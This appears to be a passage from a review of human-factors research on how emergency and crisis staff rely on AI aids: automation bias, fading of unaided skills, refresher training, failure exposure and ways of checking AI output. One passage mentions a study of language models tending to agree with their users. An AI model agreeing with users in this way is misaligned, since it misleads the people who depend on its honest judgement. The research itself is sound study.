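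Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students worked by hand in the first and last blocks and with the aid in the three between. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid was right every time until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Because half the students had their second session at night, 16 were tired when the aid failed and 16 were rested.

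Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 tired students did. Students also checked more at night across both sessions. They took an average of 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair and looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 19.6 seconds and 92% by day. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had checked less and less as the session went on. When that diagnosis came, they looked at an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings, while the nine who caught the error looked at all of them.

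The extra care had drawbacks. The students also had to click an icon, whenever it appeared, to confirm a radio link. By day they did this faster with the aid. At night they grew slower over the session even with it, and they rated the whole session as more effortful. They did no worse at night on a second side task, recording carbon dioxide levels.

The more automated aid helped tired students most while it was available, since they found faults as quickly with it at night as by day. But when they returned to manual work in the last block, they were considerably slower at night than by day. Students who had used the simpler aid showed no such gap. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, and with only 16 students in each group, the result needs to be replicated.

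The researchers' explanation is that people who know they are tired try harder to avoid mistakes, though they add that this may hold only when the workload is fairly low. A duty officer on the second night of a flood may have no effort to spare for checking, and Parasuraman and Manzey argue that competing tasks lead to complacency. One night without sleep is also different from a week of short nights. An agency should therefore not count on tired staff to be careful.

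The findings about side tasks and manual work seem more useful for planning. In an operations centre, the side task that people do less well may be the incident log, and colleagues will need an accurate log if the AI aid fails. It would also make sense to have someone rested take over, especially if the aid has been choosing actions as well as summarising information. Small offices would have to arrange this with a neighbouring county before the flood.

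### What training can change

Training could plausibly make a first failure less surprising. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, recommends letting people experience a failure during training, so that their first does not happen on the job. Training could also help a dispatcher whose knowledge of the situation is out of date. She cannot learn to remember assignments she never made, but she can practise a quick routine for updating what she knows, such as calling each crew in a fixed order and writing down where it is.

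Incomplete checking is a harder case. Staff can learn which two or three facts would expose a wrong recommendation, which helps because nobody will check everything. Whether they check those facts with six callers waiting depends largely on how long it takes. The students in Berlin were warned, told to check and given several hours of practice, but nearly half of the rested ones still followed the wrong diagnosis.

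Design matters more here. Staff can check a suggested priority more quickly when the aid shows the caller's own words beside it, and they know which suggestions to check when the aid flags those with low confidence. Wickens and colleagues recommend flagging low confidence to protect against automation bias, but this helps only if the aid's confidence is low when its suggestions are wrong.

Wickens reports that making an aid's workings or data visible reduced the harm from its failure in 12 of 15 studies and increased it in none. He warns that the display must stay simple, because a crowded screen adds to the workload it is meant to reduce. He also suggests a lower degree of automation, which reduces the harm from a failure but gives up some of the benefit when the aid works.

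Most agencies buy their software and cannot redesign it, but they can often choose which functions to use. A dispatch centre might keep the transcription and keyword alerts and turn off the automatic ranking, so that dispatchers still decide which call comes first.

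## How fast do unaided skills fade, and what preserves them?

A dispatch centre that leaves automatic ranking on has to arrange for its dispatchers to practise ranking calls themselves, which they would do all day if it were off. How much practice they need depends on how fast the skill fades, which researchers have studied far more closely in pilots and students than in crisis staff.

### Faded, never learned, or gone

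Suppose the software that ranks calls has run for two years and then goes down for a day. A dispatcher with ten years' experience finds that her skill at ranking calls has faded. A colleague who joined last year learned the job with the software on, so he has no earlier skill to recover. The supervisor who wrote the old ranking rules has retired, and nobody else knows why the rules treat a fall at the quarry differently from a fall at home.

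These problems look the same during the outage because the centre ranks calls badly in each case, but they need different remedies. A refresher may be enough for the experienced dispatcher, while her colleague needs the full course that recruits took before the software was introduced. No course can recover what the supervisor knew unless she wrote it down or taught it to someone before she left.

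### How long a skill lasts without use

Most of the research is about how skills fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues found that unused skills faded faster in mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. This is bad news for crisis staff, because the jobs they hand to AI tools, such as summarising reports and ranking calls, are almost entirely mental.

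A 2020 review of safety-critical professions by Vlasblom and colleagues found, as Gan and Gan summarise it, that skill retention depends on the initial training, later practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task. An agency therefore cannot assume that a skill lasts for a fixed time. Two dispatchers who last ranked calls on the same day may have retained quite different levels of skill if one of them learned the job more thoroughly.

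The length of the gap in practice still matters a great deal. Kluge, Greve and colleagues (2014) asked 46 people to start up a simulated industrial plant after three weeks or six months without practice, with visual cues on the screen to guide their eyes. The three-week group did better than the six-month group whichever version of the cues they had, and the length of the gap was the best indicator of skill loss. On-screen prompts, and perhaps checklists, may help someone who is out of practice, but an agency should not expect them to make up for a long absence.

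### What pilots keep and what they lose

Like crisis staff, airline pilots hand much of their routine work to automation and must sometimes take it back. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator. Gan and Gan report that those who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and working out what to do next.

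If the same holds for dispatchers, a drill could easily test the wrong thing. A team may find the paper forms, work the radio and fill in every box correctly, but still struggle to decide which of nine callers should get the last ambulance, so the drill has to include that decision.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) measured how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. A pilot's recent flight practice predicted the result better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked manual handling to recent flying. So a dispatch supervisor who needs someone to work without the software should perhaps ask who last did so, rather than who has been there longest. (Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already set minimum amounts of recent practice.)

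These two studies compared pilots without assigning some to fly more than others. Choosing the 126 at random helps make them representative, but pilots who are good at flying by hand may still choose to do it more often, which could explain some of the link between practice and performance. The finding is plausible, though, because it agrees with experiments on other tasks in which researchers controlled the practice.

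### The colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence on AI comes from doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI aid can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors perform unaided after they start using such an aid routinely.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the study. It covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland did without AI, 795 in the three months before the AI aid arrived and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, rather than 145.

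The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be slight or large. After adjustment for other factors that might explain it, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once the aid was introduced.

If the aid caused the fall, three months were enough to cause it in experienced specialists. But the study was observational, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign exposure to AI. Sánchez points out that detection may have been changing for other reasons, that the season may have mattered, and that patients may have differed between the two periods. Following similar centres without AI over the same six months would have helped to rule out the season and any general trend. Having each doctor review the same recorded colonoscopies before and after would have removed the differences between patients.

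Even if the effect of AI is real, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have grown used to waiting for the software's mark and searched less hard without it, though they could still have found the adenomas had they tried. Sánchez leaves this possibility open, as do Gan and Gan. It matters for training because doctors who have slipped into a habit may need little more than a reminder and a few sessions with the aid off, rather than the practice needed to rebuild a faded skill.

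A second study would help settle the matter, but when Sánchez last searched four databases, on 20 August 2026, he found no others that had directly measured unaided performance after exposure to AI. He could have missed one, because he worked alone, chose studies selectively and did not accept preprints as evidence. The Polish result gives hospitals and dispatch centres good reason to test their own staff, but they can't rely on it to predict how much skill those staff will lose until somebody repeats the work.

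It is also a weak argument for refusing the aid. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, this kind of software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that gave up the software to protect its doctors' skills would probably miss more adenomas on ordinary days in order to do better on the days when the software fails.

### Learning with the aid from the start

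The Polish doctors were already experts when they started using the software. Someone who trains with an AI aid from the first day may never build the skill, but there is even less evidence for this.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Gan and Gan, it showed that AI help can affect what people learn, and that the outcome depends on how they use the help. Learning a library is a short task, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a recruit over a year in a dispatch centre. But trainers can act on the finding that how people use the help matters. With the same software and the same number of calls, one recruit might get practice by ranking the waiting calls himself before checking the software's order, while another accepts that order and gets no practice in ranking.

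*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to emergency work. It covers a free hotline in India where counsellors talk over WhatsApp with people in distress. In March 2025 the hotline gave its counsellors a "copilot" that drafts a reply when they ask for one. They can send the draft, edit it or discard it.

Of 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 39 (69.6%) agreed that the copilot had improved their counselling skills, and only 7.1% disagreed. One counsellor said in an interview that she tends to speed up and forget empathy, and that the drafts remind her of it. But another had decided not to use the copilot at all, to learn crisis counselling properly. A third feared that relying on it too much would leave her without skills of her own when she had to move from text messages to telephone calls.

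The survey didn't measure skill, because counsellors only reported what they believed about themselves. Nobody tested them without the copilot before it arrived and again some months later. People who always have the aid judge their own fading skills badly, because they can easily mistake a good draft on the screen for something they would have written anyway. The survey also went only to people who had used the copilot for at least a month, so it left out those who had tried it briefly and given up. Counsellors' fears of losing a skill are no better as evidence, since those who worry about losing it may not be losing it.

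Both groups could be right. Someone who has read thousands of well-phrased drafts may have learned better phrases and still be slow to start writing without a draft. Earlier work at the same hotline found that counselling with the copilot improved on 23 measures of quality, but those measures covered the counsellor and copilot together.

The message records show roughly how much writing the counsellors still practised. Over seven months, 108 of them sent 94,209 messages while using the copilot, and they substantially rewrote its draft for 27,778 (29%) of these. The most common change was to remove a question, often to let the person in distress set the pace, so the counsellors were still using their judgement about what to say. But they wrote from scratch less often, and they would need that skill if the copilot stopped. Some had already faced this on a small scale, as 8.9% of those surveyed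 mentioned technical problems, including blank replies and drafts that failed to appear.

The hotline could test whether skills had grown or shrunk by giving counsellors the same practice conversations, without the copilot, at the start and after six months. Experienced colleagues would score the replies without knowing when each was written. A group that had worked without the copilot throughout would show how much people improve anyway. One counsellor was already using a different AI tool to set herself quiz questions and practise through role-play. That may well be a good way to build an unaided skill, provided she answers by herself.

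### What a refresher can do

Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum has spent years studying skill fade in operators of automated plants. These operators rarely have to start up a plant, but when they do, they must get a long procedure right. Writing an evacuation alert without AI may soon be a similar task for emergency managers.

In the group's simulator, participants have three or four minutes to start a waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters in the correct order, which takes 13 steps in the basic version. They also have to record the level of one tank every 50 seconds. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments on this task, each with 80 engineering students. One used the fixed sequence, another added a branch that depended on a temperature, and the last required students to run a second procedure alongside the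 main one.

The timetable was the same throughout. Students trained for two hours in week 1 and started the plant again without help in week 3. In week 2, three quarters of them had a refresher of about half an hour, which took one of these forms:

- Practice: four start-ups with the manual at hand.
- Skill test: a single start-up without the manual, after instructions that a small town's water supply depended on it.
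- Mental rehearsal: exercises such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence, without running the plant.

The remaining students had no refresher. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes each group made on its first attempt in week 3.

| Task | Practice | Skill test | Mental rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
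| Sequence with a branch | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two procedures at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

During training, students who later got no refresher made between 11% and 27% of the possible mistakes, depending on the task. Two weeks later they made more than half. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss, because the training figure comes from each student's best attempt and the later figure from their first attempt after two weeks. Even so, people evidently forget a procedure quickly when they have learned it in one afternoon.

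Across the three experiments, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them more than a skill test did. The difference between the test and mental rehearsal was too small to be reliable. On the branching task, the refreshers together did not reliably beat having no refresher, although practice clearly beat the test.

The test's weak result is a little surprising, because psychologists have often found that taking a test helps people remember more than further study does (the "testing effect"). Most of that research used words and texts, however, and Frank and Kluge suggest that the effect may be less likely when people have to control something that keeps changing. The same may be true for dispatchers, whose queue of calls also keeps changing.

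Frank and Kluge nevertheless conclude that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher, arguing that it takes less time. Their own figures make this hard to accept, since all the refreshers took about half an hour and practice left the fewest mistakes. The comparison was also uneven because the practice group did four start-ups and the test group did one, so four tests might have done as well as four practice runs. An agency with half an hour to spare should probably spend it on practice. Mental rehearsal is still useful for a night shift that cannot take anyone off the desk, because people can do it with a pencil.

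The experiments are often relevant to spaced practice, meaning practice split into several sessions with gaps between them, but they do not directly test it because the refreshed students had half an hour more training than the others. To show that the gap itself helps, the researchers would have needed a group that did the extra start-ups in week 1.

### The first attempt

*Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) used the fixed sequence again, with 76 students. One week after training, half of them practised four start-ups. A week later, on the first attempt, these students produced about 267 litres of purified gas on average, compared with 138 for the others. They were still ahead on the second attempt, but from the third attempt on, the groups did not differ significantly.

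A few minutes of trying brought back most of the skill for the students without a refresher, so they had not lost it altogether. This fits a theory described by Frank and Kluge that people keep what they have learned but lose ready access to it. In an emergency, though, the first attempt may be the one that counts, as when a county loses its alert-writing tool during a flood and officers must write an evacuation alert themselves. The county could have them write a few practice alerts when the river forecast first looks bad, or in the weeks before a supplier withdraws a product. These students had been away for two weeks, so it is unclear whether a warm-up would work as well after a year without practice.

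The experiment also tested stress by having half the students give a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17 in front of two unfriendly judges in white coats before the final session. Stress did not reduce their output, but they took fewer tank readings. Students who had a refresher took all three readings when calm and an average of 2.4 when stressed. Those without one averaged 2.1 when calm and 1.6 when stressed. The refresher improved performance in both conditions but did not make people less sensitive to stress. An agency that wants staff to keep up the incident log under pressure may need them to practise the log as well as the main task.

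Students who had taken the refresher scored no differently on a written test at the end from those who had not. By then everyone had started the plant five times, which may have brought the knowledge back. Even so, a quiz can be a poor check of readiness, since the two groups scored about the same on paper just after one had done half as well as the other at the controls.

### How often, and on what

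In *Cognitive Readiness*, a 2016 talk, Kluge concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for a rare task such as a plant start-up. The talk described an experiment with two groups. One did nothing for three weeks. In the same period, the other ran a simulated plant for 20 minutes in each of two weeks after training, on routine tasks that never required a start-up.

An agency cannot rehearse every task. To choose among them, Kluge recommends rating each by difficulty, importance and frequency. Writing an evacuation alert is hard, important and rare, so it is a high priority for rehearsal. Entering an address is easy and happens hundreds of times a day, so it is a lower priority unless the software has taken it over completely.

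The experiments offer less guidance on how often to practise. The refresher came one week after training, and the test one week after that. Frank and Kluge say their results do not extend to gaps of months or years. The participants were all beginners, and Frank and Kluge expect experience on the job to slow the loss a little without preventing it. Recommending practice every three or six months is therefore a judgement that these studies cannot confirm. A sensible agency might start with short gaps and lengthen them only if people's first unaided attempts stay good.

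Some evidence suggests that refreshers work outside the laboratory. *What should I do now?* reports on two small field studies in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians who refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 participants did three short game-like sessions on teamwork and afterwards showed more of the behaviour the sessions had taught. The teamwork study compared people before and after, so something else may have contributed to the change. But the employers fitted the sessions into working hours, which is often difficult.

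Staff can also practise outside live emergencies. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases found in routine work. A dispatch centre could reduce this problem by building exercises from its own recorded calls, including the dull and confusing ones.

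### When the knowledge leaves with the people

A centre's unaided performance can fall even if nobody's skill fades. Suppose it replaces a fifth of its dispatchers each year, old and new staff leave at the same rate, and recruits learn only with the ranking software. After three years, about half of the dispatchers will never have ranked calls without it. The change is easy to miss while the software works, because the newcomers may be doing very well with it.

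Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often expect their old abilities to return when they withdraw an AI system, but may instead find that they have too few skilled staff, that people trust their own judgement less, and that they have lost tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. The work may also have changed, because forms, categories and expected response times that suited the software often remain after it is switched off. For example, a dispatch centre's call screen might no longer have a place to note why one call should come before another, because the software never needed it.

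Frimpong argues for this claim but does not measure it. One of his examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and dropped, and he acknowledges that there is no independently verified account of how recruiters worked afterwards. Organisations have little reason to publicise the skills they have lost. The mechanism is still believable, and small emergency offices are especially exposed to it because many have only one full-time employee and can lose everything that person knew if they resign.

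Refreshers only restore skills that people have already learned, so recruits who have never worked without the aid need a period of doing so. Ideally they would work beside a colleague who remembers how, and the centre has to arrange this before that colleague leaves. It also helps to record the reasons for the old rules along with the rules themselves. If a new dispatcher knows that quarry falls come first because the quarry is forty minutes from the nearest ambulance, they can also work out what to do about a fall at the new wind farm.

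## Can training teach people to notice that an AI tool is wrong?

A dispatcher who can still rank calls by herself also has to notice when the software ranks them badly. Laboratory volunteers who have seen an aid fail are better at catching the next failure, at least when it is the same kind. The evidence for general courses on AI is much weaker. Nearly all the research is on doctors and students.

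### How often specialists follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image was a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

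| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch expected inexperienced readers to be misled, but he told the Radiological Society of North America that the effect on highly experienced readers surprised him.

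These figures don't include readings made without any suggestion, so part of each gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that specialists can be badly misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Wrong advice seems to be worse than no advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than a control group that saw none. When the AI gave its answer without reasons, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the public on 75.5%.

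A missing warning can do similar harm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers that the software had failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the software. The study was small and included an unusually high number of software errors. Still, a dispatcher who waits for the software to flag a whispered call faces much the same risk.

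Experience protects people from AI errors more in some studies than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more radiology training protected doctors from a language model's errors, though only 20 residents took part. Teaching recruits to rank calls before they use the software may therefore help them catch its mistakes and work without it.

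### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Failure exposure means letting trainees experience the aid's failures during training instead of only telling them that failures occur. Much of the research comes from the Berlin laboratory that tested students after a night without sleep. This research uses the same simulated space capsule, with an aid that detects and diagnoses faults.

In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, some students received false diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that students who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the aid reported no fault, they looked at the capsule's readings no more often than the other students, so the training had not taught them to check for faults the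 aid had missed.

Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite error, a missed fault, with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. Everyone first practised finding and repairing faults by hand. The researchers then introduced the aid, told everyone that it could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid detected all ten practice faults for half of the students and missed two for the rest. The students had to record every fault, and the researchers told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so anyone who overlooked a miss would learn of it.

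During the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the failure rates were 22.2% and 18.2%. The warned students had apparently learned from one real miss what the others learned in training, but in a dispatch centre that first miss could harm a caller.

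The final fault came with a false diagnosis, which 74% of the students followed. The training made no difference here, as the proportion was almost the same in both groups. Students who caught the error had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed the diagnosis.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how 88 students responded to false diagnoses from an automated aid. All were told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half then received a false diagnosis at the start of the working session. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received a false one. Nine of the 44 students without an earlier failure followed it (20.4%), but only two of the 44 who had seen one did so (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no reliable difference.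 The result agrees with a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which people who had experienced failures in training were less complacent.

The researchers stopped the simulation after the last diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong advice, six had not checked all the evidence. Four had opened every relevant reading but could not correctly report what it showed. One had noticed the contradiction but could not clearly explain his decision. A supervisor who only checks whether staff opened the right screens would have passed five of these 11 students.

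Both failures in that experiment happened within one session, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process and were tested a week later. During training, each used an aid that was fully reliable, one that gave wrong diagnoses, or one that missed faults. In the test, everyone experienced both a wrong diagnosis and a miss. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. They may have learned to worry about faults the aid didn't report, but to assume that the diagnoses it did give were correct. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than misses did.

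In these experiments, people learned to watch for the kind of fault they had already seen. Bahner and colleagues think this is reasonable, because someone who has only seen an aid miss faults has no evidence that its diagnoses are wrong. They recommend that training include a failure of each of the aid's functions. If dispatch software flags urgent calls, suggests priorities and fills in addresses, trainees would need to see all three go wrong. Seeing it fail to flag a whispered call would probably not make them check the addresses.

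Language models are harder to cover in training because they have no short list of functions. A model summarising field reports can leave one out, confuse two bridges or invent a road closure. It is unclear whether someone who has caught an invented closure will be better at noticing a missing report, so trainers should not assume so.

### What courses on AI have shown

An agency may find it easier to send staff on a general AI course than to plant faults in its own software. Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed such a course. The 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

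The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

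Three doctors who did not know which version each physician had seen scored the answers. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference was probably larger on the cases that contained errors, and would have been about 28 points there if scores on the other three cases were unaffected.

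It would be easy to conclude that the course did not work. But, as Sánchez points out, everyone in the trial had taken it. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice and does not measure what the training achieved. That would require four groups: physicians with and without the course, each receiving either correct or faulty advice. The benefit of the course would then be

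benefit = (points lost to faulty advice without the course) − (points lost with the course)

The Pakistani trial gives only the loss among physicians who took the course, which was 14 points. The course prevented a loss of 11 points if physicians without it would have lost 25, but it prevented nothing if they would also have lost 14.

Some experiments compare people with and without training, but they measure other things. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether people could learn to predict a language model's failures from descriptions of where it tends to go wrong. Their predictions improved for exam questions in 10 subjects and got worse in 4, perhaps because some descriptions were hard to apply to actual questions. Staff who are told that "the model is weak on local geography" could have the same difficulty, because they still have to recognise which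 sentences in an alert depend on local geography.

Other studies suggest that training can change habits or opinions. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who did a role-playing exercise about how these models learn rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did. But that study was about resisting persuasion, and people can feel more competent without catching more errors. An agency should test its staff with faulty output rather than ask them whether the course was useful.

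A comparison group can also receive training. Koyuturk et al. (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, showed everyone a short introduction to AI, which mentioned that language models tend to agree with their users. One group then learned five strategies for dealing with this, and the other learned five general tips for writing clearer prompts. A dispatch centre could compare two courses in the same way, so that any difference in results comes from the course content rather than the extra attention. It could then give everyone the better course.

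### Warnings and explanations on the screen

Software can also warn people as they make a decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians. Participants needed at least ten hours of training on language models, according to the trial's registry entry. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained planted errors.

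One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The group with this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, but the comparison is rough because the trials used different models and participants. Everyone in the 2026 trial had also taken a course, so the trial shows that a warning can help people who already have some training, but not that warnings work better than courses.

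The warning, which the researchers called a "nudge", gave the physicians new evidence rather than just a reminder to be careful, because three other models had assessed each recommendation. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together, so either one might have little effect alone.

A county could have trouble copying this. If all the models rely on the same mistaken field report, they may all approve the same mistaken summary, and the officer will see a green light. The warning also depends on three more models, which may be unavailable in a storm. Staff would need to know that the absence of a light doesn't mean the summary passed the check.

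More information on the screen doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. One way to measure whether it does is

D = (share of right advice that people follow) − (share of wrong advice that they follow)

Someone who follows all the advice scores zero, and so does someone who follows none of it. Someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 points.

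*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared different ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With one version, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, so D was 11.6 points. With another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice, so D was 12.8 points. The second version made people follow more of both but hardly improved their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

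Written explanations can have the same effect. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among people without AI experience, a text explanation persuaded 76.7% to accept the suggestion when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. An explanation can sound sensible even when its conclusion is false, so it can't replace the caller's own words.

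Unlike training, changing the software also helps the person on the night shift who missed the course, but only while that software is in use. Staff can take a habit of checking to the next product, although they may have to learn its typical faults again. An agency that can afford both training and the software change should switch the warning display on for some exercises and off for others, because staff may otherwise learn to check only when a warning appears.

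### Checks that can expose a silent failure

To catch an error that triggers no warning, staff have to quickly compare the output with something else. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

An officer can check an AI tool's output against an independent source, for example by comparing a drafted evacuation area with the official flood map or phoning the crew whose report mentions a collapsed bridge. Some evidence suggests that making sources easy to reach helps. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged them to rely on right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

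The source used to check an AI tool's answer has to be independent of whatever the model received. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test in which Omar and colleagues gave six language models 300 medical cases, each containing one false detail. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models built on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A prompt designed to prevent this cut the average from 66% to 44%. Newer models may do better, but an officer should not treat a chatbot's answer as confirmation of something she told it. If a field report puts a flooded bridge on the wrong river, an AI summary of the report may well repeat the error and add convincing detail.

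Checking a long summary takes more planning, because nobody has time to reread four hundred reports. The officer can draw some at random and see whether the summary treats them properly. If the model has mishandled a share q of the reports, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is roughly

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the model has mishandled 5% of the reports, a random sample of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of thirty has a chance of nearly 80%. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal a summary that is badly wrong throughout, but it can easily miss a single lost report. It makes sense to check every report that mentions trapped people and to sample only the rest.

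Staff can give the tool a task they have already solved, such as summarizing last year's flood reports, and compare the result with their own careful summary. The support for this check comes from practical reasoning rather than experiments. It can expose an out-of-date map or a supplier's update that has changed how the tool behaves. Staff can do it at the start of a shift or when a service comes back after an outage.

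Passing the check is only mildly reassuring. If a tool gets n known cases right in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence (from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p). Thirty correct answers are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and even this assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard, so a tool that answers a hard test question correctly may still get an easy one wrong. A supplier may also have used well-known past disasters to train or tune the model, so an agency should prefer test cases that it has never published.

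A dispatcher can decide a call's priority before seeing the software's suggestion, then look again if the two differ. Sánchez similarly describes good reliance on AI as clinicians forming their own hypotheses first, treating the output as one piece of evidence and investigating any disagreement. He offers this as a framework and has not measured its effect.

Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When their answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched 48% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they switched 34% of the time. This suggests that people who have already decided can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but often abandon a sound judgement. These figures come only from people who decided first, so we cannot tell from them whether seeing the suggestion immediately would have been worse.

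Judging first might also have helped the four Berlin students who looked at the readings without taking them in. They might have noticed the problem if they had needed those readings to reach their own diagnosis. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

The check works best when the officer can make her own judgement in seconds. She can't summarise four hundred reports before reading the AI's version, but she can write down the three places that worry her most and see whether the AI's summary includes them. The check won't catch a mistake that she and the software both make, so she still needs to check the map or telephone someone before making a decision that would be hard to reverse.

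### When people reject good advice

Rejecting good advice is a common error too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In 14.6% of them, students ignored correct advice and gave a wrong answer, more often than they followed incorrect advice.

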